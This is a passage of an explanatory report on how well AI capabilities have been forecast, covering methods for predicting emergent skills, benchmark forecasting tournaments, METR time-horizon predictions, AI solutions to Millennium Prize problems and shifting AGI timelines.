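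Other internal signals may cover more tasks. Liu and colleagues compared the activity inside a model on different tasks and found that tasks with similar activity had similar learning curves. They could reconstruct the learning curve of a task that combines simpler ones, such as translating a word and putting it in capitals, without testing that task throughout training. The reconstructions accounted for 68 to 84% of the variation in most models. However, Liu and colleagues recorded activity only on prompts that the model answered correctly, so the method can't forecast a skill that no model has yet shown.

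### What GPT-3's developers could have done in early 2020

Before OpenAI trained the full GPT-3, the natural way to predict whether it could write a Python function from a description would have been to test the smaller GPT-3 models. The largest of these, with 13 billion parameters, used about a thirteenth of the full model's training compute.

Sampling was the most practical option. The team would have needed a set of problems with tests, like the 164 in HumanEval. With 100,000 attempts at each problem, the 13-billion-parameter model would have generated 16.4 million programs. At about 100 tokens per program, this would have taken roughly 1/7,000 of the compute used to train GPT-3.

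We can't know how many of those programs would have worked. Chen and colleagues found that a GPT model with 12 billion parameters scored near zero on HumanEval even with 100 attempts per problem, but easier problems might have produced some successes. A forecast from such low rates would also have been rough. If the 13-billion-parameter model had succeeded once in 10,000 attempts, the formula of Hu and colleagues would give the full model a success rate of 1.5% with α = 0.3 and 8% with α = 0.5. From either figure, OpenAI could have expected some working Python, which no one is known to have predicted.

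Fine-tuning would have been less useful for a forecast that far ahead. The 13-fold gap in compute is about three times the longest lead that Snell and colleagues achieved. OpenAI could have narrowed the gap by fine-tuning a checkpoint from a quarter of the way through GPT-3's training, but by then it might have been simpler to ask that checkpoint to write a program. Codex shows how strongly fine-tuning can affect a skill, but OpenAI trained it on far too much code for it to show what a model could do with a few examples in a prompt.

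The team could not have watched for a precursor, because Olsson and colleagues did not publish their study of induction heads until 2022. Even if the team had known about induction heads, they would have learned little about the model's ability to write Python. Induction heads form very early in a large model's training and help with all kinds of text, and nobody has identified a part of a model that reliably forms shortly before it can write working programs.

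All of these methods require researchers to specify a skill first. Sampling needs a way to recognize a correct answer, fine-tuning needs examples of the task, and an internal alarm needs a known precursor. Howe tested a signal that did not depend on a particular skill, using networks that memorize first and learn a general rule later. The signal seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning, but it raised false alarms in a follow-up test. It had mainly been responding to changes Howe had made to the training.

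*Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025) finds skills that nobody has named. It breaks the loss down by individual example and by direction of change in the network's parameters, then groups examples that improve together. Some of the groups correspond to recognizable skills. The method detects improvements only after they have happened, so it could help researchers notice a new skill during training but not predict it.

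OpenAI's researchers eventually gave GPT-3 a docstring, and they could have tried this on the smaller models first. As far as is known, they did not think of asking for a web page before outside users did, so they would have had no reason to forecast skill at writing web pages.

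## How well people have forecast new abilities

Most forecasts of what AI will be able to do come from people's judgement rather than curves fitted to small models. A forecaster looks at past scores, thinks about what developers might try next, and gives a number or a date. Enough of those dates have passed to compare the forecasts with the results. Most forecasters expected too little progress on maths and programming tests, but several well-known predictions about AI's effect on work gave dates that were too early.

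### Two years of forecasts on MATH

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best scores that AI systems would reach on four benchmarks by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. Professional forecasters competed for $5,000 per benchmark on the platform Hypermind. One benchmark was MATH, a set of problems from maths contests, where the best score at the time was 6.9%. Steinhardt (2022) reports in *AI forecasting one year in* that the forecasters predicted 12.7% for June 2022, and the result was 50.3%. On MMLU they predicted 57.1%, and the result was about 68%. The forecasters had given scores that high a very low probability. Progress was also somewhat faster than predicted on a video test, but slower on a test of whether image classifiers can withstand pictures altered to fool them.

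The size of the MATH error depended partly on luck. Google published the 50.3% result, from its Minerva model, on the day the forecasts resolved. The previous record was about 7%, so if Google had published a day later, the forecast would have been slightly too high. But the same forecasters had predicted a score of just over 50% for 2025, so they still expected models to reach that level three years later than they did. Steinhardt had found even that prediction surprisingly optimistic.

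Hypermind also limited how much uncertainty forecasters could express. To get a second opinion, Steinhardt paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record. Samotsvety worked without this limit and gave about a one in four chance that the record score on MATH would be above 50.3% in 2026.

Forecasters did better the next year. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) scored his predictions from July 2022 and found that the results on both MATH and MMLU fell well within his range. The public forecasting site Metaculus did slightly better than he did, while Hypermind's forecasters badly underestimated MMLU again. In a separate tournament, superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting world events) at first gave only a 5% chance to MATH scores above 55% in 2024, but the record had reached 69.6% by June 2023. AI experts in the tournament did better,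 though some may have heard about Minerva before making their forecasts.

### Forecasts for 2025

The newsletter AI Digest ran a larger test around the start of 2025, asking its readers to predict the best scores at the end of that year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the results for 421 people. While the survey was open, OpenAI's o3 model raised several of the records.

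| Benchmark | Record at first | Record after o3 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning problems; human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real Python bugs) | 55% | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | not given | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | not given | 60% | 72.6% |
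| FrontierMath (very hard maths problems) | 2% | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

This is a good record for a year of rapid change. Two forecasts were almost exactly right, although anyone who answered after OpenAI announced o3 already knew that FrontierMath scores had jumped to 24%. Two others were 12 to 20 points too low. The only overestimate was for SWE-bench Verified, a programming test. Forecasters reasoned that developers would train hard for such a prominent benchmark and that scores usually climb quickly once they pass the midpoint. Epoch AI finds these arguments sound and can't fully explain why scores fell short of the forecast.

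The same people were much less accurate about events outside the benchmarks. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualized revenue of $16 billion, but it was $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did.

### The LEAP panel

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys AI scientists, economists, superforecasters and members of the public every month in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP. Its experts expected slower progress on FrontierMath than the AI Digest's readers did. They gave even odds that models would reach 55% by 2027 and 75% by 2030, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that the score had reached 94% by September 2026. Todd, a writer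 who sits on the panel, had predicted 32% for the end of 2026, which was higher than most forecasts.

In a survey between 20 November and 20 December 2025, a panel predicted the best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of competition programming tasks. The median expert forecast 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, about five years earlier than the median expert had forecast.

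That comparison is less dramatic because the problem set was small. A reader of the institute's post pointed out that the set contained only 15 problems, so 14% meant about two. The best models at the time of the survey had each solved one, and GPT-5.2 had solved five. Other models had already solved three of those five between them. Todd gives a higher score of 53% for the end of 2025, perhaps because the site changes its problems over time. Both scores are far above the forecast for 2026.

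### A famous maths problem, expected in 2054

The largest error was about open problems in mathematics. Todd reports that in a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a famous unsolved problem was about 2054. The survey's example was the Millennium Prize Problems, seven problems that each carry a $1 million prize.

AI solved a Millennium Prize Problem in less than two years. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) recounts that OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem on 8 September 2026, reportedly using as many as 10,000 agents. On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous of the Millennium Prize Problems. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*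 (Williams, 2026) describes a proof with 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof with several checkers on 21 November.

A person worked with the AI on the Riemann proof, so the proof might not count for a question that requires AI to work alone. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem*, which opened in October 2024, requires both an independent AI and publication in a peer-reviewed journal. Its median forecast is December 2035, from only 17 forecasters.

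In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP), Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help people solve, a Millennium problem by 2040. That is equivalent to a constant chance of about 6% a year over 15 years. This was a much better forecast than 2054, but it still implied that an early solution was unlikely. The experts disagreed widely. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a quarter of them put the chance at around 81% or more and another quarter at around 30% or less.

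The 2054 figure may not be a date that any researcher wrote down. In earlier surveys in this series, respondents gave a few pairs of years and probabilities. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that analysts fit a curve to each person's answers and then combine the curves, and that both steps involve judgement. But no reasonable choice at either step is likely to move the figure from 2054 to 2026.

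Earlier surveys in the series have a mixed record. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed the 2016 survey, in which 352 researchers predicted 32 milestones, and judged that overall they had got the pace of progress "just right". *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023 and found that their median date for machines to outperform people at every task was 13 years earlier than it had been a year before.

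### Forecasts of longer tasks

On 14 January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who had come third in the AI Digest survey, predicted what METR's 50% time horizon would be at the end of the year. This is the length of software task that the best model completes half the time, and the record was then about five hours. Cotra's median forecast was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. Extending the trend since 2019 gave slightly less than 20 hours, but Cotra raised the forecast because recent progress seemed faster.

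A month later METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. At METR's doubling time of 131 days, that would become nearly 70 hours by the end of December. On 5 March Cotra called the January forecast much too conservative and guessed that the year-end horizon would be over 100 hours, which assumes a further acceleration. Nobody is likely to be able to confirm the figure, because METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

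Part of Cotra's error came from the data. At the 165-day doubling time METR was still using in early January, a five-hour horizon would have grown to about 27 hours by the end of the year, compared with about 42 hours at a 131-day doubling time.

Cotra had also given a 10% chance that by the end of 2026 AI would carry out all AI research, with no people needed. Other forecasters thought this too high. Cotra wrote in Planned Obsolescence (2026) that 10% felt about right again after the Opus 4.6 result. With less than a month left, it looks very unlikely to happen, but one outcome is little evidence of whether 10% was reasonable.

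Results on the same benchmark had disappointed some forecasters six months earlier. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had thought it plausible that more reinforcement learning would bring eight-hour horizons by August 2025. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of a little over two hours. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Greenblatt wrote that progress had been somewhat faster than in the past but "didn't involve any very large jumps". Wildeford, in *GPT-5*, also saw mostly incremental updates since o3.

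Greenblatt was right about GPT-5 but underestimated the progress that followed. He forecast a doubling time of about 170 days over the next two years, and cut his probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to 15%. If we start from METR's later, higher figure for GPT-5, his doubling time implies a horizon of seven to eight hours in February 2026. METR measured 12 hours for Opus 4.6, with a margin of error wide enough to include his figure. METR's finding in November that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed is stronger evidence that the steady pace did not last.

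### Predictions that came too early

Leaders of AI companies, by contrast, have tended to be too optimistic. Todd judges them only slightly so, and suggests that what they expected within six months usually took between six and 18. That is generous, since 18 months is three times as long as they forecast. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five prominent predictions by August and counted four as wrong. The wrong ones included Dario Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Sam Altman's that agents would join the workforce in 2025. The correct one was that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

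In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, so its forecast can soon be checked. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* quotes the company's description of powerful AI, which includes matching or exceeding Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, and gives its author's reasons for being sceptical. The Riemann proof supports the forecast for mathematics, but the forecast also covered biology, computer science and engineering.

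*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, is easier to check because it makes many numerical predictions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, found that progress in 2025 had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace, so a year of real progress covered about eight months of the scenario. They later raised this estimate to about 75%. Scores on SWE-bench Verified reached 74.5% in mid-2025, well below the predicted 85%, while OpenAI's revenue was slightly higher than predicted. Progress on time horizons matched their intended forecast, but was only two-thirds as fast as on the graph they had published, which contained an error.

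Todd, citing a later update, says that events have moved 70 to 90% as fast as in the scenario, which roughly agrees with its authors' revised figure. This is remarkably close for such an aggressive forecast, though authors grading their own work have many chances to be lenient.

Forecasters have often underestimated how fast benchmark scores would improve and overestimated how fast wider effects would arrive. An analysis for Open Philanthropy found this in a Metaculus tournament with cash prizes, where forecasts were too low for benchmark scores but too high for computing power, research output and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators. Revenue is the clear exception. Todd reports that superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Most forecasters correctly expected little change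 in output or employment across the economy by now.

### Why forecasters were wrong

Todd gives two main reasons for his low forecasts. One is that progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster trend would continue. He often chose a number halfway between the old and new trends, but the faster one continued. Cotra made her January forecast in a similar way, starting from the trend since 2019 and adjusting upwards.

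The other is that he read S-shaped curves as straight lines. On an S-curve, steady progress multiplies the odds of a correct answer (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong) by the same factor in each period. Suppose a model's score rises from 2% to about 4% in six months, so that the odds double. A straight-line forecast, which adds two points every six months, gives about 14% after another two and a half years. If the odds keep doubling, the score will be about 57%. A reader of Steinhardt's first review cited LAMBADA, the test of finding a passage's last word, on which the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year.

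The same mistake can also make forecasts too high near the top of the curve. Forecasters who expected scores on SWE-bench Verified to keep climbing steeply from 72% overestimated later scores.

New training methods are harder to allow for because they change the trend itself. Wildeford says the models that shocked people after GPT-4 were o1 and o3, which OpenAI trained to reason at length before answering. Their scores on expert-level maths, science and programming were far higher than people had expected. Even a careful forecaster who extended the scores of earlier models would have missed this.

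Forecasters can predict a benchmark score by listing the improvements that developers might make, as Steinhardt did for the MATH benchmark in 2022. He expected only some of them to happen and to add about 14 points. Nearly all of them happened, and the score rose by 18. He had also forgotten that later models would train on more data. His forecast was still good because he had allowed for a wide range of results.

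Todd made a different kind of error about open maths problems. He gave only a 7% chance that AI would solve one as hard as a Millennium problem by December 2027, because he expected a large gap between difficult questions with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and problems that need a new idea. That was a reasonable belief about how abilities relate to each other, and extrapolating trends more carefully would not have corrected it.

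### Which forecasts people check

Reviews of old forecasts do not choose them at random. AI Forecast Ledger says it picks the "loudest" predictions, and people who make bold public claims probably do worse than cautious forecasters. Its score of one in five is therefore weak evidence about company leaders in general. Todd's review has a different slant because he published it weeks after the Navier–Stokes result, when underestimates were easy to recall.

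The people who make forecasts are also unusual. The AI Digest found its participants mainly through X and its own newsletter, and half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. They did well in 2025, but they might have been just as optimistic about progress in a slow year. Steinhardt raises a similar doubt about experts. In 2022 he expected experts to do worse than professional forecasters, partly because of casual hallway conversations, but in 2023 those who made formal predictions did better, perhaps because experts willing to put a number on record know more than the rest.

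The forecasts leave out some of the best-informed people. A participant in both contests commented on Steinhardt's second review that he had skipped the MMLU question because he had known GPT-4's score for months.

### How far apart forecasters are now

The AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, changed its forecasts sharply on 10 November 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. A company would rather rely on such a system alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually every task before 2028. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given even odds of an AI researcher of this kind arriving before 2029.

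Their main reason was METR's November assessment of Anthropic. They calculate from METR's estimates (a twofold speed-up, perhaps 80% of it due to AI) that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. Among the model's runs that matched this estimate, the median date for a superhuman researcher was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

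These dates depend heavily on an uncertain estimate of the speed-up. METR said it would not be surprised if the true factor were only 1.3. If AI accounted for the same share of that smaller speed-up, it would contribute a factor of about 1.2 rather than 1.7, and the case for 2027 would be much weaker.

LEAP's forecasters expect a comparable milestone more than 20 years later. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional at 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of a person. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such a system existed before 2100. Assuming that happens, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.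 Including the 20% chance that it doesn't happen moves the date for even odds later, to somewhere between 2050 and 2065.

The panel answered in April and May, before AI solved a Millennium problem and before METR's study of Anthropic, so its members may have changed their minds since. Their short-term forecasts already looked low. They expected METR's 80% time horizon to be between 3 and 3.5 hours at the end of 2026. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR put Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours 6 minutes.

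Other evidence suggests that even accurate forecasts of this benchmark are a poor guide to how well models do ordinary work. Naam calculates that the original *AI 2027* scenario implied 80% time horizons more than 110 times as long as those in OpenAI's and Google's data on their own research. Some of that gap probably comes from how Naam made the comparison. But a forecaster who thinks real projects are much harder than test problems can accept every recent benchmark score and still expect AGI around 2050.

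AI company staff and the public also have different expectations. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, surveyed Anthropic's staff and US adults, and found that 91% of the staff but only 39% of the public expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. More than half of the staff, but only one in 20 US workers, expected AI to be capable of at least four-fifths of their own current work by then. The staff can see unreleased models, but they also chose to work at a company whose success depends on such progress.
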